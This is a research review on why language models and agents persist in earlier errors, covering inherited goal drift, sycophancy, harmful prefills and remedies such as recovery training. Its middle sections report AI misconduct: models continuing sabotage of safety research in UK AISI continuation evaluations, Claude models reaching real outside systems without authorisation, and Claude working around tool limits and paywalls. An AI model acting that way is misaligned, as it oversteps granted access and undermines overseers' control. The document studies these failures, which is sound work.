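Menon and colleagues expected models to drift more when the history was their own, because earlier work suggested that models can recognise and favour their own output. The results don't clearly support this. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed another model's drift but readily departed from its own past behaviour. However, the tests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of authorship. The earlier steps in the goal-reversal test had been correct under the old prompt, and the researchers never gave a model the same history attributed to two different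 authors.

In a longer version of the experiment, the system prompt instructed the agent to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the agent for those 32 steps and the next ten, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified profit as the current goal and invested each new quarterly budget accordingly, but they did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

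This looks like escalation, but a cautious newcomer might also leave an existing investment alone. The model had both the portfolio and a record of how it came about, so either could explain why it didn't sell. Separating the two would require giving a model the same portfolio without that record. If it still didn't sell, the history could not be the cause.

Unclear instructions explain some of the failures. GPT-5-mini recovered only partly when the system prompt did not explicitly say that the goal applied to existing holdings, but consistently when it did. The explicit wording made little difference to the other models, and the 32-step test already used it.

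A general weakness in following the system prompt is a less likely cause. When the system prompt and a user's instruction directly conflicted, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the models most prone to inherit drift.

The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the tests in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. They think the simpler choice of actions may have made recovery easier. The exact ranking of the models is uncertain because they ran only five simulations per condition in the emergency room and ten in the hedge fund. The hedge fund's takeover under pressure also relied on a single drifting run, which adds to the uncertainty.

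### Histories of misbehaviour

Researchers use the same method to test whether a model would continue serious misconduct. In a continuation evaluation, the model receives a history in which the assistant has begun to misbehave, and it can carry on or stop. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), applies this to research agents inside an AI company. A separate model wrote histories in which the agent reasoned about sabotaging a safety project and began to do it. The institute cut these histories off at various points and had Claude models continue from there.

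Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four sabotaged anything when they began a task from scratch, so the history made a difference for three of them. The effect was small compared with the hedge fund task, where some models adopted almost all of the drift. Buying the wrong stocks is an ordinary mistake, but safety training teaches models to reject sabotage, which they can recognize when it is described openly in the history.

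The rates may also be low because models don't see the earlier misconduct as their own. Wang and colleagues, whose work on recognising inserted text was discussed earlier, asked models after a similar evaluation whether they had written the history themselves. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said it had not. A model that attributes the misconduct to someone else might stop during the evaluation but still continue misconduct of its own, in which case the evaluation would underestimate the risk.

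It is unclear how often Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion, because it may deny having written anything so bad even if it had. To find out, the researchers would have needed histories in which Opus 4.5 had itself misbehaved seriously, and these are hard to obtain. Their other experiments also showed that recognising inserted text and resisting it are only weakly related, so recognition may affect the continuation rates less than the 88% suggests.

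UK AISI also notes that all four models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, so they may have behaved better because they were being tested.

### Replaying real incidents

Studying real misconduct by a model avoids some of these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be sealed off, and the models had read in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 continued for more than 1,800 actions while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were a simulation.

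Anthropic suspected that the model kept going mainly because it had already started. To test this, researchers replayed the transcript from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder came last in the context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% when two did and 40% when three did.

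Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It is the closest this literature comes to measuring commitment pressure in a working agent, because the instruction stays the same and only the amount of later activity changes. But each added turn also makes the reminder older, and models may give less weight to older instructions regardless of what comes in between. In the added turns, the assistant also carries on despite the reminder, which the model may treat as evidence that the reminder doesn't apply. Repeating the test with turns of unrelated work, or with the same turns attributed to another agent, would help to separate these explanations.

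The model's reading of the evidence changed along with its actions. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said the results were real after only 1% of its actions, and described them as part of the simulation after 72%. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the model in the incident had read a prompt saying it had no internet access, and the copies had not. Its users had given it a false premise, and its own earlier output may have only preserved that premise.

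Questions inserted at different points suggest that Mythos 5 held the premise more firmly over time. Soon after settling on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of its answers. By the 250th action, this share had fallen to about 15%. It dropped almost to zero after the first compaction but rose to about 40% after the second. Summaries can therefore weaken or strengthen an earlier view, presumably depending on what they leave out.

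Researchers also had nine models take over at the points where the original ones had gone wrong. Mythos 5 stopped in about 23% of replays of its own transcript, and the other models in at least half. On Claude Opus 4.7's transcript, Opus 4.7 was also the least likely to stop, at about 17%. This pattern is consistent with an authorship effect but doesn't establish one, because Anthropic chose these transcripts for the models' misbehaviour in them. A model with a particular weakness will look worst at the point where that weakness led to an incident, whether or not it favours its own words.

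Opus 4.7's behavior also shows that whether a model carries on depends heavily on whether it thinks its course is wrong. It never continued the open sabotage in UK AISI's evaluation. In its own incident, it knew the company was real but assumed the exercise covered that company, and it kept acting against the company's system in about 69% of replays. When a notice in the system said access was not permitted, that figure fell to 23%, and the model mostly just read pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. If momentum alone had driven the model, the notice should have made less difference.

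### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Ordinary conversations can go wrong in a similar way. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reported that performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task when a user revealed the instructions bit by bit instead of giving them all in one message. Putting the same pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

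Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, offered a complete solution too early and then relied on it too much. For example, a user who asks for a dinner recipe and mentions a nut allergy two messages later may get the same recipe without the walnuts but with the pesto, which often contains nuts. The model is sticking to a token commitment, but it also has to combine information from several messages, which is harder in itself.

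When Li and colleagues replayed conversations with the model's earlier replies blanked out, scores rose only slightly. This suggests that the models' own replies account for only part of the loss, and that spreading the information out accounts for much of the rest. However, the two projects used different conversations and models, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### Other reasons to carry on

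An agent may persist because training rewards it for finishing. Suppose reinforcement learning gives a score of 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. An agent that stops gets 0. If it continues with a probability $p$ of success, its expected score is $p$, so continuing is at least as good as stopping even if $p$ is one in a thousand. If an honest report of failure earned a score of $q$, stopping would be better whenever

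$$p < q.$$

If rewards for completion have taught an agent to finish by any means, it should keep pursuing the task but drop a plan as soon as another looks more promising. Commitment pressure should also keep it attached to the particular plan, even when a better one is available. The coding agent that keeps clearing the cache fits commitment pressure, while one that tries the cache, then the network, and then deletes the failing test fits rewards for completion.

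Anthropic's incidents include a good deal of the first kind. One internal research model lost access to its assigned target and went looking for others. When researchers replayed this with instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that the target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. It would look as stubborn as the others if judged only by the length of its transcript.

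These cases show that an agent can carry on because it has no way to exit, but not that completion rewards taught it to do so. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. The reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on, which it should have done if the rewards had directly encouraged it.

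An agent may also persist because it has lost information. If a summary omits a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it because it has no record of the failure. Showing the agent more of its history would then help, whereas under commitment pressure it could make things worse. Even an agent with the full record can't tell that its plan is wrong if the feedback is poor, such as a test that usually passes whether or not the plan works.

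Sometimes continuing is the right decision. If each further attempt takes time $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time to success is $c/p$. The agent should switch only if this exceeds the time $S$ that a new approach would take:

$$\frac{c}{p} > S.$$

If each attempt takes ten minutes and has a 25% chance of success, the expected time to succeed is 40 minutes, so an agent that would need an hour to start again should carry on. If the chance is only 10%, the expected time is 100 minutes and it should switch. The formula does not include the hours already spent. Past failures matter only because they lower the estimate of $p$, and an agent that has failed twenty times in a row has good reason to lower it a lot. An agent would be escalating if it carried on even though its own estimate favoured switching, or if it kept the estimate high because the plan was its own.

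A transcript rarely shows which of these causes was at work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases with minimal real-world impact in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of accepting it. For example, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, published that April, also describes the model sometimes taking concerning actions to get past obstacles to finishing a task.

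In both examples from October, Claude kept working on the task but changed its method, which fits a reward for completion better than attachment to a plan. It would also fit a model that took the restriction for a technical fault. An experimenter could test for commitment by giving two agents the same restriction, one at its first step and the other after fifty steps of visible work, with everything else the same. If training to finish tasks is the whole cause, both agents should work around the restriction equally often. If commitment pressure contributes, workarounds should be more common after fifty steps, and less common when the experimenter hides those steps or attributes them to another agent.

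## Do these failures share one cause?

Two failures share a cause if changing one thing in a model changes both. Similar behavior isn't enough to show this. A model that finishes a forged note and an agent that keeps patching a broken script both continue something they should stop, but they may do so for unrelated reasons.

### Four tests

If commitment pressure causes all four failures, researchers should find the following:

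- Hiding the model's earlier output, or attributing it to someone else, weakens every failure.
- Models that are more prone to one failure are more prone to the others, even among models of equal ability.
- Switching off the same internal component weakens every failure.
- Making models larger or training them further changes all the failures together.

The comparison across models needs a control for ability, because weak models do badly at most things. Suppose two failures have a correlation of $r_{12}$ across models, and their correlations with general ability are $r_{1A}$ and $r_{2A}$. The correlation that remains among equally able models is

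$$r_{12 \cdot A} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1A}\,r_{2A}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1A}^2)(1-r_{2A}^2)}}.$$

If the two failures correlate at 0.40 with each other and each correlates at −0.63 with ability, almost no correlation between them remains after controlling for ability. Researchers would also need nearly 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and models from one family count for less because they share training data.

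Ability doesn't always protect a model from sycophancy, so researchers have to measure its effect. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages in which they were more accurate. For a Qwen model on one set of exam questions, the rank correlation between accuracy and sycophancy was 0.88, but the comparison covered only six languages. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between reasoning ability and resistance to wrong suggestions.

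The table shows how the four failures fare on the four tests.

| Failure | Weakens when earlier output is hidden | Correlates with the others at equal ability | Depends on a shared component | Changes with the others under scale or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a harmful prefill | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Defending an error after agreeing with a user | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
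| Justifying an answer already chosen | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Supported |
| Persisting in a failing plan | Supported | Untested | Untested | Supported |

Eleven of the sixteen cells are untested. Models that complete a harmful prefill usually refuse the same request without it, and some agents abandoned their goal only when their context contained a history of doing so. But hiding text can't weaken a commitment that forms before the model writes anything, and models often gave the same answer after researchers removed their reasoning. No study seems to have hidden a model's concession to a user while keeping the user's messages unchanged.

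The two "supported" marks in the last column are based on the effect of reasoning. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often across paired questions, and some agents recovered better from a bad history when they could reason. Both results are weak evidence for a common cause, because reasoning improves so much else.

### Do the same models fail in several ways?

Few researchers have measured more than one of these failures in the same models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) comes closest to correlating them. In Gemini models, sycophancy correlated at 0.40 with failures of truthfulness and at 0.36 with failures to refuse properly. Each accounts for at most 16% of the variation. The baseline condition had 2,949 responses, but a correlation across responses can arise because some prompts are difficult in several ways. Testing for a common cause requires a correlation across models, and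 a single family doesn't include many models. General ability could also explain correlations of this size, as in the example above.

Susceptibility also varied widely between kinds of sycophancy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Gemini models averaged 3.27 when users wanted their egos flattered and 1.72 when users proposed something unethical. A model can therefore resist one kind of pressure and give in to another.

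*Talked Out of the Truth* reports that when a model's answer was sycophantic, its reasoning usually was too. The rates of sycophancy in answers and in reasoning differed by an average of only 1.39 percentage points in single-turn tests and 0.77 in longer conversations. But the reasoning and the answer came from the same response, so they should agree whether the reasoning produced the answer or merely defended it. The small gap therefore doesn't show that two separate failures share a cause.

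*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several human biases. All seven showed anchoring on average, meaning their estimates moved towards a number they had seen earlier. On escalation of commitment and confirmation bias, all seven leaned the opposite way from people. This counts against a single tendency to stick with whatever came before, but the evidence is weak. The study used five items per bias, and neither reversal was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

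A model that rarely gives way under pressure may be reluctant to change any answer, right or wrong. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) issued 32,270 challenges to models that interpret images, some after a correct first answer and some after a wrong one. False assertions made the models abandon correct answers 6 to 73 percentage points more often than a control message did. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way least but also corrected the fewest errors, which fits general commitment pressure. Grok 4.6 gave way about as rarely and accepted far more corrections, so resistance to pressure doesn't have to come from a reluctance to change.

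*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy and stubbornness on the same questions in five models. A model counted as sycophantic if it adopted a user's unsupported answer, and as stubborn if it kept its usual answer when a supplied passage supported another one. In the single-message version of the test, the usual answer came from a separate run and was not in the context, so the model was not sticking to something it had written in that conversation.

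Tran found the same kind of persistence in ordinary errors. Two further preregistered experiments covered 590 persistent errors in total. Asking again, starting a new chat or allowing the model to abstain corrected fewer than 15% of them in every model tested. A lasting error can come from what a model learned in training, whether or not its earlier answer is visible.

### Looking for a shared component

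The best candidate for a shared component comes from Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*. He inserted a yes or a no as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is physically demanding. He measured how much the inserted answer changed the log-odds of a later yes:

$$\kappa(q_1,q_2)=\log\frac{P(\text{yes to }q_2\mid\text{yes to }q_1)}{P(\text{no to }q_2\mid\text{yes to }q_1)}-\log\frac{P(\text{yes to }q_2\mid\text{no to }q_1)}{P(\text{no to }q_2\mid\text{no to }q_1)}.$$

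Armstrong tested 22 downloadable models on 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 topics, measuring how much a first yes changed the likelihood of a second yes. In each model, the activations for an inserted yes and an inserted no differed along a direction that was largely the same for every topic. Removing this direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction usually changed it little.

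A common cause requires this kind of result, but the direction may just represent "yes" rather than "no". In two Qwen3 models, removing it also reversed 34% and 40% of the answers to questions asked on their own, even with the less disruptive version of the method. Armstrong did not test cases where someone else gave the first answer, so the same direction might also represent a user's "yes", in which case it would be unrelated to the model's own commitments.

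The direction also doesn't consistently make answers agree. The share of pairs in which a first yes made a second yes more likely ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another. A second no can be consistent with a first yes, for instance if the questions are whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. But logical relations between the questions can't explain why changing only the system prompt raised the share from 12% to 81% in one Qwen3 model. The model encoded its earlier answer similarly under both prompts but used it differently.

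Armstrong did not test any of the four failures. A next step would be to remove the direction and count how often a model completes a harmful prefill, defends a concession or continues a failing plan. The missing control would be to have the user say yes instead of the model. If removing the direction weakened the influence of the user's answer as much as that of the model's own, the direction would be a component for using answers in general.

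*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes another candidate cause, an attention pattern. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Agents that imitated their previous responses paid strong "diagonal" attention to them, meaning each position in the new response attended to the corresponding position in an old one. This pattern could help explain why an agent repeats a failed step. It can't explain a latent commitment, because there is no earlier response to attend to before the model has written anything.

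Finding a component is difficult even within sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reduced caving by changing the activations of selected attention heads. Sycophancy rates in two models fell to 34.4% and 25.0%, compared with 45.1% and 42.7% when the researchers used a random direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no single direction that worked, and the most effective kind of pressure differed between its two models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites work by Vennemeyer and colleagues that splits sycophancy into several components that researchers can change separately.

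Separate components could still receive a signal from a common source earlier in the computation. To test for one, researchers would have to locate a possible source in one failure, switch it off, and measure the other failures in the same model. So far they have studied the failures in different models and with different methods, which means that two descriptions of the same component might not look alike.

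### What training changes

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed caving and commitment through training. They tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, each running from early training towards a released model. They placed a moral verdict in the assistant's turn, had the user state an opinion or make a neutral remark, and then asked for the verdict again.

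Their measures separate two reasons for changing a verdict. Deference, $\delta$, is the model's movement towards whatever view the user states, averaged over both possible earlier verdicts. Commitment, $\kappa$, is the influence of the earlier verdict on the later one. If $\kappa_n$ is commitment after the neutral remark, the extra caving caused by an opposing opinion is

$$S = \delta + (\kappa_n - \kappa).$$

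In the base version of OLMo-3 7B, $S$ was 0.54, so an opposing opinion made the model abandon its verdict 54 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did. Deference accounts for 42 of these points, and the other 12 come from the earlier verdict losing influence when the user expresses an opinion. Two models can therefore abandon their verdicts equally often even if one follows users readily and the other is mainly just less influenced by its own earlier verdict.

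Near the end of its first stage of training, OLMo-3 7B showed almost no commitment. After a neutral remark, it abandoned the inserted verdict 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the verdict had no influence. Text prediction had evidently not made the model stick to whatever statement appeared in the assistant's turn. When training moved to a mixture that included instructions and responses, the extra caving caused by an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps.

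Later training could increase or reduce caving. Across 29 lineages, caving changed by a median of 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the released one. In OLMo-3 7B, training for the ordinary chat version reduced caving, while training for the reasoning version increased it. But Huang and Cai tested the reasoning version with its reasoning left empty, so it may cave less in normal use.

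Models with the same base also changed their verdicts under pressure on different questions. One account described putting peanuts in a friend's biscuits because the friend was deathly allergic to nuts. For this account, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's probability of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%. In Meta's chat model, built on the same Llama base, the probability rose only from 49% to 60%. Huang and Cai found such differences across the set of questions, even after allowing for how easily each model changed its verdict without pressure. The hypothesis of a single drive that training only strengthens or weakens would not predict these differences.

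None of this covers all four failures, and a general trend across generations of models wouldn't show whether they share a cause. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared 60 models and found that newer ones hold their position more often, but newer models are also better at mathematics. Two failures can both become less common because developers worked on each of them separately.

Results across model sizes don't clearly support a common cause either. Increasing model size did not remove self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. Armstrong found that more attention heads responded to an earlier answer in larger models, but the effect of that answer did not grow consistently. No experiment has measured all four failures across models of different sizes.

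### Where the failures come apart

Extended reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task, but Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's bias towards its own work. This is evidence against a single cause with a single fix, but the two results come from different models and tasks. In the running-total task, a model can recalculate the latest step, whereas a reviewer has to find a fault in a whole program. A better comparison would test one model on both tasks with the same amount of reasoning.

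Written reasoning can also reduce one failure while making another easier to hide. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that it made models less sycophantic overall, especially when their original answer was right. When models still agreed with the user, their reasoning sometimes justified that agreement. Some increase in misleading justifications is unavoidable, because a model that writes no reasoning can't produce any.

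Caving poses a different problem for the common-cause hypothesis, because commitment pressure should make a model less likely to cave. Kumaran and colleagues needed two mechanisms to explain the models' behaviour, a pull towards the earlier answer and too much weight on disagreement, and the same two accounted for behaviour in another domain. A single tendency towards consistency would explain only the pull towards the earlier answer.

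The evidence on authorship is also mixed. Gemma stuck to a visible answer only when it seemed to be Gemma's own, but other models followed wrong drafts and bad histories that someone else had written. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models stuck to their own earlier reasoning about equally strongly whether it was good or bad. This looks like a general pull from earlier text, but it doesn't rule out an authorship effect because the models had written that text themselves.

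Even telling a model who wrote a text has inconsistent effects. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as someone else's. The models also seemed to prefer text they had really written, but this preference disappeared from the average score when the researchers excluded two models that were poor at telling good text from bad. In Khullar and colleagues' study of code reviews, the stated author hardly mattered, but real authorship did. A theory based on a preference for one's own work would have to explain why the label mattered in one study and real authorship in the other.

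### Four hypotheses

Four things could explain why these failures look alike. The simplest is that models have a single drive for self-consistency. Models may instead use their context in the same general way each time, with different features of the text triggering each failure. They may also lack practice in recovering from certain kinds of mistake. Finally, the failures may have separate causes and only look similar.

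These explanations make different predictions about caving. A model with a strong drive for self-consistency should cave less and complete more harmful prefills. A model that follows its context too readily should do both more often, because the user's objection and the prefill are both part of the context.

| Hypothesis | Attributing the earlier text to someone else | Models that cave more often | Practice in recovering from one failure |
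|---|---|---|---|
| One drive for self-consistency | Weakens every failure | Complete fewer harmful prefills | Reduces every failure |
| General conditioning on context | Matters only if attribution changes what text is likely to follow | Complete more harmful prefills | Helps when another failure has a similar trigger |
| Missing practice in recovery | Matters if training covered only one of the attributions | No fixed relation | Helps mainly in similar situations |
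| Separate causes | Depends on the failure | No fixed relation | Helps with that failure only |

A drive for self-consistency fits Gemma's behaviour in the latitude experiment, but it doesn't explain caving or answers that form before the reasoning. It also doesn't explain why a model refuses to continue a harmful answer as soon as a new turn begins, even though the text is still its own. The drive may exist and other forces may sometimes overcome it, but those forces would then account for much of the behaviour.

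By contrast, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sycophancy and several other failures occur because models are too inconsistent across related prompts. For example, a model's answer to a factual question shouldn't depend on what the user already believes. They propose training models on groups of prompts whose answers ought to agree, instead of judging each answer alone.

The two accounts measure consistency in different places and can both be right. Suppose a model picks one of two phones in 60% of new conversations and the other in 40%, then always sticks to its first choice. It is perfectly consistent within each conversation, but two independent conversations agree only

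$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

of the time. Commitment pressure has then preserved a partly random choice. A model could therefore need more consistency between conversations and less within them.

General conditioning on context explains why models follow text they did not write. Kwon concluded that it accounts for most of a prefill's influence, and that a small additional part is specific to safety training. The quality of the text can also matter. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, performance fell by 34% when a wrong suggestion came with a misleading justification written by a model, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of wrong suggestion.

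The latitude experiment is harder to explain with this hypothesis, because Gemma gave no weight to an identical answer from another model. The hypothesis can explain why Gemma treated its own answer differently if Gemma learned that people return to their own answers more often than to a stranger's. But then attribution is one of the triggers, and researchers have to find out when it matters.

A lack of practice at changing course explains why small amounts of training helped models refuse partway through a harmful answer or correct an error in their own turn. A comparison from Tsui supports this explanation. Qwen3-32B solved 4.5% of problems containing an inserted error with its thinking mode off and 89.4% with it on. Both modes use the same weights, so the model had evidently learned to recover in one mode but did not use that skill in the other.

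That comparison doesn't separate the effects of practice from those of the extra calculation that thinking allows. Adding "Wait" in the ordinary mode raised the score to 79.3%, which suggests that much of the ability was already available. As with the harmful prefill, a lack of practice explains only why nothing stops the model, so this explanation complements general conditioning more than it competes with it.

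Separate causes remain plausible because most of the direct comparisons are missing. The sycophancy results favour this view, since even different ways of caving seem to use different components. The case for separate causes would be stronger if researchers switched off a component that reliably affects one failure and found no change in the others. Finding no correlation among ten or twenty models would add little, because a study that small could easily miss a real one.

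On present evidence, general conditioning and missing practice together explain more than a single drive does, including the influence of other people's text and the effect of small amounts of training. But this combined explanation is harder to refute, because neither part requires all four failures to increase and decrease together. Its better fit is only weak evidence for it until it yields more precise predictions.

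### What "it continues its context" leaves out

Every output of a language model continues its context, including refusals and corrections. If a user objects to a right answer, the model can continue the objection by giving up the answer or continue its own earlier turn by keeping it. The explanation that models continue their context fits both outcomes equally well, so no result could count against it.

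An explanation of a failure has to identify which feature of the context matters and the direction of its effect. It also needs a baseline and a condition in which the failure should disappear. Shallow safety alignment is a useful explanation for the harmful prefill because it predicts that training on refusals later in a response will help, and that prediction could have been false.

For an agent with a failing plan, a comparable claim would be that each additional visible step makes it less likely to stop, even when the evidence against the plan stays the same. Replacing those steps with unrelated text of equal length should then restore its likelihood of stopping. If it doesn't, context length is a better explanation than commitment to the plan.

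In the phone comparison, the commitment would have to form before the model writes its reasoning. The order of the phones might push the model's activations towards the first one, and this early preference might then determine which features the reasoning mentions. Researchers could test this by reversing the preference inside the model while leaving the order unchanged, and stopping the intervention before the verdict. If the reasoning still favoured the first phone, the early preference would not be the cause.

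## Does one remedy work on several of these failures?

After a model writes a wrong claim, developers can delete the claim from the context, present it as someone else's, or interrupt the model before it builds on the claim. They can also act earlier, by having the model reason before it commits to an answer, or by training it to recover from errors or ignore misleading cues. Most of these remedies help with at least one kind of error, but few researchers have tried the same remedy on several kinds.

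### Hiding or relabelling the earlier output

Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window on the running-total task, in which a model adds one number per turn. The window keeps only the latest few turns, so fewer of the model's own mistakes remain in its context. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for more turns as the window got shorter.

The task suits this remedy unusually well. If $S_t$ is the total after turn $t$ and $v_t$ is the new number, then

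$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t.$$

The model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word, so it loses nothing when older turns disappear. An agent repairing a program, however, may need a test result from fifty steps ago. The window also keeps the latest total even if it is wrong, so it would not have helped the model in Serval's ledger experiment, which kept counting from a single wrong number.

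*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* compared several ways of shortening real conversations, with GPT-5 judging the answers. Replacing each earlier model reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full replies. The answers were also about a quarter shorter, because the models repeated themselves less. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, lowered it a lot.

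In one of these conversations, the user asked for code that grouped data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code that caused a bug in the new code, but it wrote a correct version when it couldn't see the earlier code. However, 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own, so some of the results show only that the old replies were unnecessary, not that they did harm.

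*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) attributes the harm to outdated guesses about what the user wants. Each of the model's replies contains such a guess, which stays in the context after the user has corrected it.

Relabelling a model's own output as a user's message changes only its apparent source. Models corrected more errors when these appeared in a user's message than in their own turn. But they also tend to give users' claims too much weight, so a model might accept a relabelled error that it would otherwise have rejected.

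### Interrupting and checking

An interruption inserts text at the point where the model would continue and leaves the earlier text in place. With no additional training, inserting a marker for a new turn made models refuse partway through a harmful answer, and inserting the word "Wait" made them correct planted errors.

Telling a model to check its work is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues instructed models at every turn to check their last total and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps became more accurate at first, but the checks filled the context, and accuracy later collapsed more sharply than without them. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on hardly improved, because they had no self-conditioning left to remove, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

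The check can also take place in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, including programs and tutorials, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The reviewer saw either the conversation that had produced the piece or only the piece itself. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of reported problems that were planted errors, with recall $R$, the share of planted errors found:

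$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the old session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the old session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh session. Song originally reported that the fresh session also beat the single review, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unverifiable records and averaging the remaining runs.

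*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that the fresh session and the single review also differed in whether the reviewer could see the original request. It cites another of Song's experiments, in which a second round of review raised the number of false alarms by 62%.

Even the fresh reviewer found only 1.4 of the five planted errors on average. It also reported 3.1 problems that matched none of them, though some of these may have been real.

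### Reasoning before committing

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove it, and their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made reasoning models less inclined to continue patterns in the context. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. The reasoning that the researchers inspected never referred to earlier answers. If that is why the models were immune, reasoning helps for much the same reason as the sliding window, because earlier answers no longer influence the new one.

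Reasoning cannot help when someone else writes the opening of the answer and the model continues directly from it. It can also come too late for a latent commitment.

### Practice in recovering from errors

Recovery training shows a model what to do after a mistake. Qi and colleagues used it to teach models to refuse partway through a harmful answer, and others have used it for mathematics and code. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues worked with two Gemini models that are now obsolete. Each model solved a problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and tried again.

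At first they rewarded only a correct second attempt. The models learned to give their best answer immediately and then leave it alone, which earns as much on the training problems as real correction does. The researchers therefore added a stage that trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. They also added a bonus to the reward for the second attempt,

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

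where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing an error earns $\alpha$, spoiling a correct answer costs $\alpha$, and leaving the result unchanged earns no bonus. The table shows the results as percentages of all problems.

| Task | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
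| Mathematics, after training | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Code, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Code, after training | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

In mathematics, training turned the second attempt's 11.2-point loss into a 4.4-point gain. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The training mostly taught the model when to keep its answer, which is nearly the opposite of curing commitment. In code, most of the improvement came from fixing more errors.

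Kumar and colleagues also found that a model trained on a fixed collection of mistakes got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

Later methods therefore use the model's own failures. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) took reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, cut it off halfway and had the model continue from there five times. They then trained the model to write the continuations that reached the right answer, but not the flawed first half. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 37.5%.

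Training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions raised it to 34.7%, so practice in recovery can account for only 2.8 of the 7.5 points. Even 2.8 may be too high, because the recovery examples came only from problems the model had failed at least once and were probably harder than the ordinary ones. Some of the first halves may also have contained no error. On a programming test, the recovery-trained model was 1.5 points ahead of the one trained on correct solutions, although both had trained only on mathematics.

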